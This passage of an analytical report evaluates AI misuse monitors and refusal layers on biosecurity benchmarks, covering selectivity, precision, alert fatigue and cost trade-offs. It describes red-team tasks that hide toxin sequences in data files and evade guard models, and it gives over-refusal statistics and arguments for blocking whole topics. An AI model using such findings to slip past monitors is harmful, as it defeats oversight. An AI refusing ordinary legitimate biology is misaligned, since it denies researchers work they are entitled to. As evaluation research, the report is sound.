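| Model | Openly harmful prompts refused | Riskiest targets refused | Human proteins refused | Selectivity (points) |
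|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87.7% | 57.9% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8 |

The other two, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored about the same as Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.6 behaved almost like Rule R. Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt about the riskiest targets, so Opus 4.7 mostly added coverage elsewhere, refusing more than twice as many prompts about human proteins.

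A model could score high here without being able to recognise bad intent. Official lists and database labels determine which targets count as riskiest, so a rule that looked up each target would score a perfect 100. That rule would be another Rule R, with dangerous organisms and toxins as its region. A matched pair rules out only shortcuts that depend on what the two requests share. The prompts about dangerous targets also describe legitimate research, and a protein that binds a toxin might well be an antidote.

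### Splitting selectivity between layers

Companies often use a model through a provider that already refuses some requests, and then add a monitor, or controller, of their own. If the whole system turns out to be selective, either layer could be responsible. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, divides the credit between them, using the *RefusalBench* sets and two measures:

- Legitimate intervention, *B*, is the share of legitimate tasks on which the system intervenes, by adding a warning, removing part of the answer or refusing.
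- Selectivity, *S*, is the share of prompts about the riskiest targets on which it intervenes, minus the share for human proteins.

To pass, a system needed an upper confidence bound on *B* of at most 20% and a lower confidence bound on *S* above zero.

For each request, let *P* be 1 if the provider refuses and 0 if it doesn't. Let *D* be 1 if the controller intervenes on a request that reaches it, and 0 otherwise. Whether the system intervenes at all is then:

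*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*) × *D*

Averaging *I* over the risky prompts and subtracting its average over the benign ones gives *S*. Since *I* is a sum, *S* is one too:

*S* = (provider's refusal rate on risky prompts − its rate on benign prompts) + (controller's added rate on risky prompts − its added rate on benign prompts)

Averaging *I* over legitimate tasks gives *B*, the provider's refusal rate plus whatever the controller adds. The controller can't undo a refusal, so *B* can't be lower than the provider's own rate. In an exploratory round, the providers of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 33.1% and 32.0% of 181 legitimate biology questions, so no controller setting could have brought either system under the 20% limit.

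A second layer can reduce selectivity, as the running example shows. Monitor M alone has a selectivity of 0.78 within biology. If the service added Rule R behind it, the rule would catch the remaining 20% of biology misuse but also stop the remaining 98% of harmless conversations. Its contribution to selectivity would be 0.20 − 0.98 = −0.78, which would reduce the whole system's selectivity to zero.

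Mahato fixed the rules for the main test in advance, then combined each of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each of three controllers. The controllers were a Claude-family language model and a Gemini-family language model, both acting as moderators, and a set of rules about words and formatting. Two of the six combinations passed, both with Opus. Mahato then tested those two on 104 new pairs from another public benchmark.

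| | 47 sets, Gemini moderator | 47 sets, word rules | 104 pairs, Gemini moderator | 104 pairs, word rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts stopped | 47 | 47 | 92 | 95 |
| Harmless prompts stopped | 23 | 21 | 42 | 31 |
| Selectivity of the whole system | +51.1 | +55.3 | +48.1 | +61.5 |
| Provider's part | +55.3 | +55.3 | +58.7 | +58.7 |
| Controller's part | −4.3 | 0.0 | −10.6 | +2.9 |

On the 47 sets, all the selectivity came from the provider, which refused every risky prompt and 21 of the 47 harmless ones. The Gemini moderator never returned a decision to intervene. Its −4.3 points come from two harmless prompts on which it returned malformed output, which Mahato's rules counted as an intervention. The same fault on 11 harmless prompts explains its −10.6 points on the new pairs. The word rules did slightly better on those pairs, stopping 3 of the 12 risky prompts that the provider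 had let through and none of the 73 harmless ones.

Both combinations had met the 20% limit because Mahato first measured *B* on ordinary biology research tasks, where they intervened in 3.7% and 0% of cases. They stopped 49% and 45% of the prompts about human proteins. Mahato then applied the limit to the harmless half of each new pair, and both combinations failed, with upper bounds of 51.8% with the Gemini moderator and 40.9% with the word rules. Selectivity was still clearly positive.

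### Why the final action misassigns credit

Someone who looked only at the system's final behavior would see two selective products and might recommend the word rules, even though the result on the 47 sets would have been just as good without any controller. The recommendation would also transfer poorly to other models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose provider refused none of these prompts, the word rules had a selectivity of 2.1 points and the Gemini moderator 6.4, with both lower bounds well below zero.

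Mahato describes the split as accounting for what happened, and it credits each request entirely to whichever layer acts first. A controller that could have caught all 47 risky prompts by itself would still have scored 0.0 behind Opus, because none of the prompts reached it. The result shows that the controllers were unnecessary for those prompts, but not how they would have handled risky prompts that the provider let through.

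Testing a controller behind a provider that refuses nothing is more informative. In the exploratory round, a Claude moderator behind Gemini 3.5 Flash intervened on only 3.3% of legitimate questions and had a selectivity of 59.6 points, all of which came from the moderator. But Mahato designed that analysis after looking at the data, and the main test did not confirm the result. Behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Claude moderator returned malformed output for 71.5% of requests, and its selectivity was −72.3 points under the rule that penalised such failures. Malformed output at that rate is a serious fault in a product, but it is weak evidence about the moderator's judgement.

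In the exploratory round, a version of the word rules applied only to the model's answers was also close to Rule R. It intervened on 97.7% of legitimate questions, and its selectivity was −8.0 points.

### BioTIER and the models it ranks

Most tests of biology safeguards use separate sets of risky and safe prompts instead of pairs. One of the largest comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort 542 expert-written prompts into three risk sets:

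| Set | Prompts | Example | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Obtaining live high-risk pathogens | Almost nobody |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | General methods of virus engineering | Vetted scientists |
| Related biology | 144 | Textbook biology and basic facts about risky topics | Everyone |

Each of 52 models received every prompt ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most prompts from the two risky sets (96.4%), and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the fewest (5.6%). Most models answered more than 98% of the safe prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its refusal rate was therefore 72.7 points higher on risky prompts than on safe ones. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated in themes close to the boundary, such as virology and biosafety, so it could separate risky biology from most ordinary biology.

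However, the difference may overstate how well a model distinguishes risky prompts from safe ones, because the safe prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual. A rule that flagged long, practical questions would probably score above zero.

Marshall and colleagues also repeated the test on four models in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered safe prompts had changed by no more than about two points. This change, unlike the one from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, shows better discrimination. The provider's filter produced none of Gemini's refusals in the earlier run and almost all of them in July. Over the same weeks, refusals of risky prompts fell by 15 points for GPT-5.5 and 12 points for Grok 4.20. A selectivity score can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the model's name stays the same.

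SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, a 65-point gap in refusal rates. SecureBio notes that the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI's own recall figure for biology is much higher, at 94.8%, but both figures may be correct because the two organisations used different prompts and may disagree about which ones a model should refuse. OpenAI's table did not include a figure for safe prompts. SecureBio's 99% is a sign that the safeguards were not just blocking the topic.

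### Hazards hidden in data files

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, on which many systems do worse than chance. It compares 61 routine research tasks with 46 "red-team" tasks that conceal a hazard. One red-team task sounds like an ordinary request for a way to produce and purify a protein, but the attached sequence file describes a toxin. One routine task mentions cobra toxin by name, but seeks molecules that bind it, as in work on antivenom.

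Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards, so their selectivity was negative. The two refusal rates were closely correlated (0.91), which means the systems differed mainly in how much they refused and very little in what they refused. Provider filters caused most refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%.

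LatchBio, whose researchers helped write the benchmark, used part of it in August 2026 to test six open guard models, classifiers that anyone can download. For LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the company pasted the data files into the prompts and ran each guard on 33 red-team and 40 routine tasks. Figures for four of the guards show the pattern:

| Guard | Red-team tasks flagged | Routine tasks flagged | Selectivity (points) |
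|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | +21 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | −3 |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | −3 |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest | 24% | over 50% | below −25 |

Llama Guard 4 looks best with 21 points, but with so few tasks the margin of error is also about 21 points. Its category labels cast further doubt on the result. Over repeated runs, it flagged legitimate research under its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times, and red-team tasks only 3 times. It caught most of the threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix Shieldstral, because it rated a random red-team task as more dangerous than a random routine task only 41% of the time.

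LatchBio makes software for biologists and runs this benchmark on its own platform, so it has a commercial interest in showing that existing safeguards obstruct research and that better tests are needed. The comparison also puts the guards at a disadvantage, because only Llama Guard 4's published categories mention biological weapons explicitly and none of the guards could use tools to analyse a sequence. The red-team tasks avoid alarming words while many routine tasks contain them, so a guard that relies on vocabulary will tend to score below zero. The results are good evidence that these guards can't find a hazard in raw biological data, but weaker evidence about how they treat plainly worded requests.

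A newer model does better on the benchmark. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the tasks with concealed hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. If it refused every routine task it didn't complete, its selectivity is 24 points. LatchBio's headline score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is zero for a system that refuses everything. Grok 4.6 averaged 62.1% on this score, while refusing half of all tasks at random would score 50%.

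### The direction of errors

Selectivity does not show which kind of error a monitor makes. Hu measures this separately by subtracting the miss rate from the false alarm rate. A positive result means the model errs towards flagging, and a negative result means it errs towards letting things through.

| Model | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged | Direction | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
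| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 85% | +0.77 | 0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 40% | +0.30 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 15% | −0.11 | 0.59 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54% | 10% | −0.44 | 0.36 |

OLMo separates harmful from benign items much better than Llama, but it would look far worse on a test with only harmful items. Its main problem is that it flags too few items, which a lower threshold might partly correct. Llama's low selectivity is harder to fix by changing the threshold alone, but it is not fixed. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning missed 21% of harmful items and flagged 17% of benign ones, for a selectivity of 0.63, up from 0.08.

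Hu's items come from seven general safety benchmarks and mostly aren't matched pairs, so some of this selectivity may come from topic.

### Where written pairs fall short

Every selectivity score depends on someone's decision about which requests are harmful. Expert reviewers had to approve *BioTIER*'s prompts unanimously, but Marshall and colleagues still describe the risk thresholds as partly subjective. Wintermute and colleagues go further, saying that no single pattern of refusals is correct. They took their routine tasks from published research, but a cautious company could reasonably refuse to help the general public with some of them, and it would lose points for following its own policy.

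Sometimes the text contains no evidence of intent. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could send the same question about growing a virus. A monitor that reads only the question must treat them alike, so its selectivity on that pair is zero. To distinguish them, it would need other information, such as the account's history or proof of where the user works. Data attached to a request can also help if a model examines it. When Wintermute and colleagues had agents judge whether to accept each task instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when agents were asked to do the tasks. They call this result preliminary because provider filters had blocked many of the requests.

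Written pairs also resemble one another more than real users do. The benchmark behind Mahato's 104 pairs began with 30 handwritten questions, which a language model turned into variants. Mahato could not trace which pairs came from the same question, so the confidence bounds count near-copies as independent evidence. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its screening system for genome-editing plans refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are independent, the true refusal rate is probably below about 1%. But all 288 came from three templates, and if each template counts as one observation, the upper bound is 63%.

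Attackers can study which requests get through and copy them. *BioTIER* includes no jailbreaks or multi-turn conversations, and Marshall and colleagues warn that a model with a high score could still be vulnerable to both. A monitor may be much less selective when people are trying to look harmless than it is on pairs written before the monitor existed.

### Reading a score near zero

A selectivity near zero can have several causes, and the two flag rates usually narrow them down. Kimi K2.6 scored 3.8 points on *RefusalBench* because it refused almost everything, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.4 because it refused almost nothing. If both rates are moderate, the monitor may be reacting to something unrelated to the hazard, or the pairs may differ in ways that aren't visible in the text. For a controller, the tester should also check how many hazardous requests reached it.

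A small test can't establish that selectivity is exactly zero. The word rules behind Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.1 points on 47 sets, with a lower bound of −17.0, and a range that wide is also consistent with a modest real ability. The score also applies to a single threshold, so a monitor that ranks requests well will still score near zero if its threshold is so low that it flags every request.

If the test has enough varied pairs, the labels are sound, and the requests in each pair differ visibly, a score near zero shows that the monitor, as configured, provides little information beyond the request's topic. Its catches on those requests are then evidence that it covers the category. They may still be worth having, as Anthropic judged when it blocked almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch.

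## Alert volume, precision and what a false alarm costs

Deciding whether such catches are worth having requires calculating how many false alarms come with each one and judging how bad a false alarm is.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

Flagged misuse makes up (base rate × recall) of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. Dividing the first quantity by the sum of both gives Bayes' rule for a monitor:

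precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds that a flag is right = odds of harm before the flag × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

Within biology, the ratio in brackets is 40 for Monitor M (80% ÷ 2%) and 1 for Rule R.

When harm is rare, the false positive rate matters much more than recall, because recall has little room to grow. Catching all 50 cases of misuse with the same number of false alarms would raise Monitor M's precision from 0.9% to only 1.2%, while cutting false alarms by 90% at its current recall would raise it to 8.3%.

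Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision with 100% recall | Precision with 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
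| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

If a detector at this site wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand, 98 of every 100 alarms would be false, even if it never missed an intrusion. Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. He compared his required false alarm rate of one in 100,000 with the few published test results and found that several detectors raised between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms, though the best came close to the required rate.

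Axelsson concluded that testers should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect, rather than with the number of harmless events. By that standard, Rule R's 2% false positive rate amounts to about 4,000 false alarms for every case of misuse in the traffic. Axelsson joked in a footnote that anyone who calls everything with a large red nose a clown will find all the clowns, but also Rudolph the reindeer. Rule R similarly flags everything in a region, including harmless traffic.

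The same arithmetic makes unflagged conversations look safe however well or badly the monitor works. Of the conversations that Monitor M does not flag, 99.9999% are harmless. With no monitor, the figure would be 99.9995%.

### Alert budgets

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, one person would need 667 hours, or about five months, to review Monitor M's 4,000 flags and about 21 years to review Rule R's 200,000. No team would read all of Rule R's flags, so the service would have to set an alert budget, a limit on how many flags its reviewers handle in a given period.

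When a team can review only *k* flags, the natural measure is precision at *k*, the share of harmful cases among the *k* that the monitor scores highest. Multiplying it by *k* gives the number of harmful cases caught, so at a fixed *k* the monitor with higher precision also has higher recall. Rule R gives every biology conversation the same score, so a team with time for 1,000 reviews would have to choose among its flags at random and would expect to find 0.2 cases of misuse. The team would expect to find nine in a random 1,000 of Monitor M's flags, and more if M's scores put the most dangerous conversations first. Rule R's higher recall across all its flags therefore doesn't help a team that can review only 1,000 of them.

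The highest possible precision at *k* depends on how many cases of misuse there are to find. The service's traffic contains only 50, so even a perfect monitor can't exceed 5% at *k* = 1,000. A developer should set *k* before the test, based on actual staffing, because precision can be very different at 100 flags and at 10,000.

### How reviewers respond to false alarms

In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm long before half its warnings are false. Security teams now deal with a far higher share of false alarms than that.

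*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts that one organisation's security centre received over four years. The centre's analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks, and another 27% came from failed ones. The precision of the alerting tools was therefore 0.01% or about 27%, depending on whether a failed attack counts as harmful.

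A further 49% were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly detected their target but had an innocent explanation. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people at seven security centres, who said most of their false positives were benign triggers. One example is an alert about an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because its old systems need it. A topical classifier makes the same kind of error when it flags a biology lecture.

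In a survey Alahmadi and colleagues ran before their interviews, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently gave false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that the tedium of checking alarms can burn analysts out and eventually make them insensitive to alarms. They cite the theft of customers' card data from the retailer Target in 2013. A new detection tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. Target's staff had also switched off a feature that would have deleted the malware automatically. Distrust after too many false alarms is a plausible explanation, but one case can't establish that, and interviews can't show how many attacks tired analysts miss.

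Attackers can exploit this fatigue. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to enter an alarmed building during normal operation, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Even attentive reviewers make mistakes. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was genuine 83% of the time, but they could seldom justify their decisions correctly. The base rate affects reviewers as well as monitors. Suppose someone who is right 83% of the time about both harmful and harmless conversations reviewed all of Monitor M's flags. They would confirm about 30 of the 36 cases of misuse and wrongly confirm about 674 harmless conversations, so only 4% of the confirmed cases would be misuse. A company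 that bans users after a single human review should know what percentage of the cases its own reviewers confirm are misuse.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have measured the problem on a large scale. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

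The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of all hospitalisations, and the model caught 843 of these cases, or 33%. Its precision was 12%, compared with a base rate of 7%. Alerts on a random 18% of hospitalisations would have caught about 463 cases, so the model did better than chance, but an alert less than doubled the probability of sepsis.

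Most of the catches also came too late to matter, because 660 of the 843 patients had already received antibiotics in good time. The other 183 had not, so there were 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have improved. The relevant baseline was doctors' own judgement, and the model added little to it.

Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and estimated an area under the ROC curve of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

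In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the threshold set separately at each site to give 60% recall.

| Health system | Base rate | False positive rate | Precision | Area under the curve |
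|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but MetroHealth's alerts were right more often because its false positive rate was a quarter as high. The new model is an improvement on the first version, whose precision at the same recall was only 7% to 14%.

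It still produces many alerts. The precision figures in the table treat each hospital visit as one case. If each score is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every one that came within 12 hours before sepsis. Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

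The 60% recall also leaves out some patients. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would reduce recall there to about 42%.

### The case for flagging a whole region

Alert fatigue is a reason not to send every biology conversation to a reviewer. It matters less when a flag triggers an automatic response without human review, and in that case there is a serious case for flagging the whole category.

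Part of the case for flagging a whole category is the size of the possible harm, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for blocking nearly all of biology on Fable 5. Preventing one catastrophe could justify wrongly blocking many students. A company may also be unsure whether its model is dangerous. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" level of cybersecurity capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level because it couldn't rule this out.

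People planning misuse can also disguise their requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone planning to attack it. A selective monitor tends to miss the people who take most care to look innocent, and they may be the most capable. The nine biology cases that only Rule R catches could therefore matter more, on average, than the 36 that both monitors catch.

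A flag can have mild consequences. According to OpenAI's help pages, some users whose requests touch on cybersecurity or biology see a message saying that extra checks will take time and that they can retry with a faster, possibly less capable model. A student who gets a slightly worse answer about cell division is harmed far less than one who loses an account. The same monitor could reasonably trigger a model switch at a very low probability of misuse and a ban only at a high one.

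These considerations fit into one decision rule. Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful, *L* the loss that flagging it would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of flagging it if it is harmless. The company should flag the case when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

When the probability of harm, *p*, is small, 1 − *p* is almost 1, so the rule is to flag when *p* times the loss prevented exceeds the loss a false alarm causes. A monitor can apply this rule using only the topic of the case.

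*L* includes only the loss that the flag prevents, so a milder response lowers *L* as well as *C*. Suppose switching to a weaker model inconveniences a harmless user a tenth as much as a block but prevents half as much damage. The ratio of *L* to *C* is then five times higher for the switch, and the company can justify flagging cases that are about a fifth as likely to be harmful. If the weaker model would help an attacker almost as much as the stronger one, the switch prevents almost no damage and doesn't justify flagging those less likely cases.

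### Net benefit

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whom to test or treat. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a measure called net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from catches at a stated exchange rate:

net benefit = (caught ÷ all cases) − (false alarms ÷ all cases) × *w*

The weight *w* is the cost of one false alarm as a share of the value of one catch, or *C* ÷ *L*. It can be calculated from the lowest probability at which someone would act. For a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer, that probability is 10%. At that limit, the doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for one cancer found, so *w* is 1/9.

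Vickers and colleagues compare every test with intervening for everyone and intervening for no one. In their hypothetical example, 10 of every 100 men have aggressive cancer, and a test catches four of them with nine false alarms. At the 10% threshold, the test has a net benefit of 4 − 9/9 = 3 catches per 100 men, and a biopsy for everyone has a net benefit of 10 − 90/9 = 0. A doctor who is more worried about cancer might have a threshold of 2%, which makes *w* 1/49. The test then scores 3.8 and a biopsy for everyone scores 8.2, so the second doctor is right to biopsy everyone, even though only the test has any skill.

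Flagging all biology on an AI service implies a threshold of about 0.02%. Medical thresholds are rarely that low. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, on screening for opioid misuse, considers thresholds from 5% to 50%. The case for flagging all biology therefore depends on a missed case doing far more harm, relative to a false alarm, than it does in most medical decisions.

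### When Rule R is the right policy

For the hypothetical service, let *V* be the number of false alarms that one prevented misuse is worth. The table gives the net benefit of four policies, measured in catches and calculated as catches − (false alarms ÷ *V*).

| Policy | *V* = 100 | *V* = 1,000 | *V* = 10,000 | *V* = 100,000 | *V* = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
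| Monitor M | −3.6 | **32.0** | **35.6** | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Rule R | −1,955 | −155 | 25.0 | **43.0** | 45.0 |
| Flag everything | −99,950 | −9,950 | −950 | −50 | **49.0** |

As before, Monitor M is better than flagging nothing when *V* is above 110, and Rule R is better than flagging nothing when *V* is above 4,443. Switching from Monitor M to Rule R gains nine catches but adds 195,991 false alarms, or about 21,777 for each extra catch, so the switch is worthwhile only when *V* is above about 21,777. When *V* is between 4,443 and 21,777, Rule R is worth having only if a company has no monitor as good as M.

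Broad flagging therefore becomes harder to justify as selective monitors improve. Monitor M already catches most of the misuse, so misuse is much rarer in the biology conversations it leaves unflagged than in biology conversations as a whole. Lowering M's threshold may also catch more cases with fewer false alarms per extra case than switching to Rule R. Suppose that at a lower threshold M flagged 20,000 conversations and caught 42 cases. The six extra cases would come with about 2,666 false alarms each, and moving from there to Rule R would add about 60,000 for each of the last three cases.

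Putting prices on false alarms shows how much depends on the response to a flag.

| Cost of one false alarm | Rule R beats flagging nothing if a prevented misuse is worth | Rule R beats Monitor M if a prevented misuse is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $444 | $2,178 |
| $1 | $4,443 | $21,777 |
| $50 | $222,000 | $1.09 million |

Suppose one biology misuse in a thousand would cause $1 billion of damage and the rest would cause none, so the average is $1 million. If a block costs a harmless user $50 and prevents all the damage, Monitor M is slightly better. If a switch to a weaker model costs $1 and prevents half the damage, each catch is worth $500,000 and Rule R is clearly better, though it has no skill in either case. Where a catch prevents only $10,000 of damage and a false alarm costs $1, Rule R would still be better than flagging nothing, but a company that has Monitor M should keep using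 Monitor M.

All these dollar figures are invented, and real estimates of *L* could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If that uncertainty meant that any risk of catastrophe justified broad flagging, it could also justify flagging recipes and holiday plans, because flagging everything becomes the best of the four policies once a prevented misuse is worth about 1.96 million false alarms. Rule R is better than both M and flagging everything only if that value is between 21,777 and 1.96 million. A company that prefers Rule R should be able to explain why it thinks the true value lies in that range.

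### Who bears the cost

Net benefit weights every false alarm equally, no matter who gets it. If the service's harmless biology conversations come from 5,000 people, Rule R flags each person 40 times on average, while Monitor M flags each person less than once. One switch to a weaker model is a nuisance, but someone switched 40 times has in effect lost access to the stronger model. The average false alarm may therefore cost more under Rule R. If it costs $5 under Rule R and $1 under Monitor M, the cost of each extra catch rises from $21,777 to about $110,600.

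Professional biologists were still in this position after Anthropic retrained Fable 5's classifier. This also harms people who never use the model, such as patients who would benefit from the research.

In cybersecurity, a false alarm can contribute to the harm the monitor is meant to prevent, because a blocked defender may leave a flaw unrepaired. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long agent tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. When the behavioural monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Through the API, the task stops, so the same false alarm can disrupt an automated business much more.

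### Trusted access

Providers can reduce the harm from false alarms by finding out who their legitimate users are. In February 2026, OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and security researchers who need even more permissive models can ask to join an invitation-only group. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex sent suspicious traffic to the older GPT-5.2, and affected users could regain the newer model by joining the programme. For biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards.

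Verification supplies information that the text of a request lacks. Suppose verified users account for 60% of the service's harmless biology conversations and one of the 45 cases of misuse there. If Rule R exempts them, it still catches 44 cases, and its false alarms fall from 199,955 to 79,982, or from about 4,443 per catch to 1,818. Replacing Monitor M with this version of Rule R would add about 9,500 false alarms per extra catch instead of 21,777, so broad flagging becomes the right policy at less than half the previous value of *V*.

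The rule has gained no skill at reading requests. Its region is now unverified biology users, and it flags everything they send.

The remaining false alarms fall on people who can't or won't verify themselves, which might include students, independent researchers and people who value their privacy. OpenAI acknowledges that its programme may not suit everyone, and said it planned to move in most cases from checking whole accounts to checking individual requests. That would help unverified users only if the monitor could distinguish their harmless requests from harmful ones, which broad flagging doesn't require.

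Malicious insiders or account thieves can also misuse verified accounts. In the example, exempting verified users avoids 119,973 false alarms for one extra miss, which is worthwhile unless preventing one misuse matters more than avoiding that many false alarms. If attackers learned to pass the checks and ten of the 45 cases came from verified accounts, the exemption would avoid only about 12,000 false alarms per miss. A company that valued a catch highly enough to prefer Rule R to Monitor M would then have to stop exempting verified users, and could run Monitor M on their conversations instead.

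## Estimating the incidents a monitor missed

We can calculate Monitor M's recall of 72% only because the running example stipulates that there are 50 cases of misuse. A real company knows only about the misuse it has found and has to estimate the rest. If its investigators open only flagged conversations, the monitor will have flagged every case they know about, so its apparent recall will be 100%, whether the company runs Rule R, Monitor M or a monitor that flags at random.

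### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when a test result affects who gets the definitive examination, for example when doctors take biopsies mostly from patients with abnormal scans. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that leaving out the unexamined patients makes a test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) look too high. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

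Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through the standard correction, which Begg and Greenes devised. Of 500 hypothetical patients, 100 have abnormal scans. Biopsies on 75 of them find 50 cancers. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies gives a recall of 50 ÷ 55, or 91%. The correction scales each group up to its full size:

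cancers with abnormal scans = 100 × 50 ÷ 75 = 67

cancers with normal scans = 400 × 5 ÷ 40 = 50

corrected recall = 67 ÷ (67 + 50) = 57%

This assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of others with the same scan result. Even when that is true, the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, and calculate that finding one missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In a heart disease study that had found 32 missed cases, finding 25 or 40 instead would have moved the estimate only to 68% or 62%.

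Misuse monitors have this problem in an extreme form. Suppose the service checks 10,000 random conversations that Monitor M did not flag. No result would give an estimate close to the true recall of 72%. The check has a 98.6% chance of finding none of the 14 misses, which would put the corrected recall at 100%. If it finds one, that case counts as about 1,000 misses, and the estimate drops to 3.5%.

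### How catches lead to more flagging

A company that estimates risk from the misuse it has caught overestimates the risk in the categories it already flags. This bias can grow if the company also uses those cases to decide where to look next, because it then assigns more reviewers to a category such as biology, and they find more misuse there.

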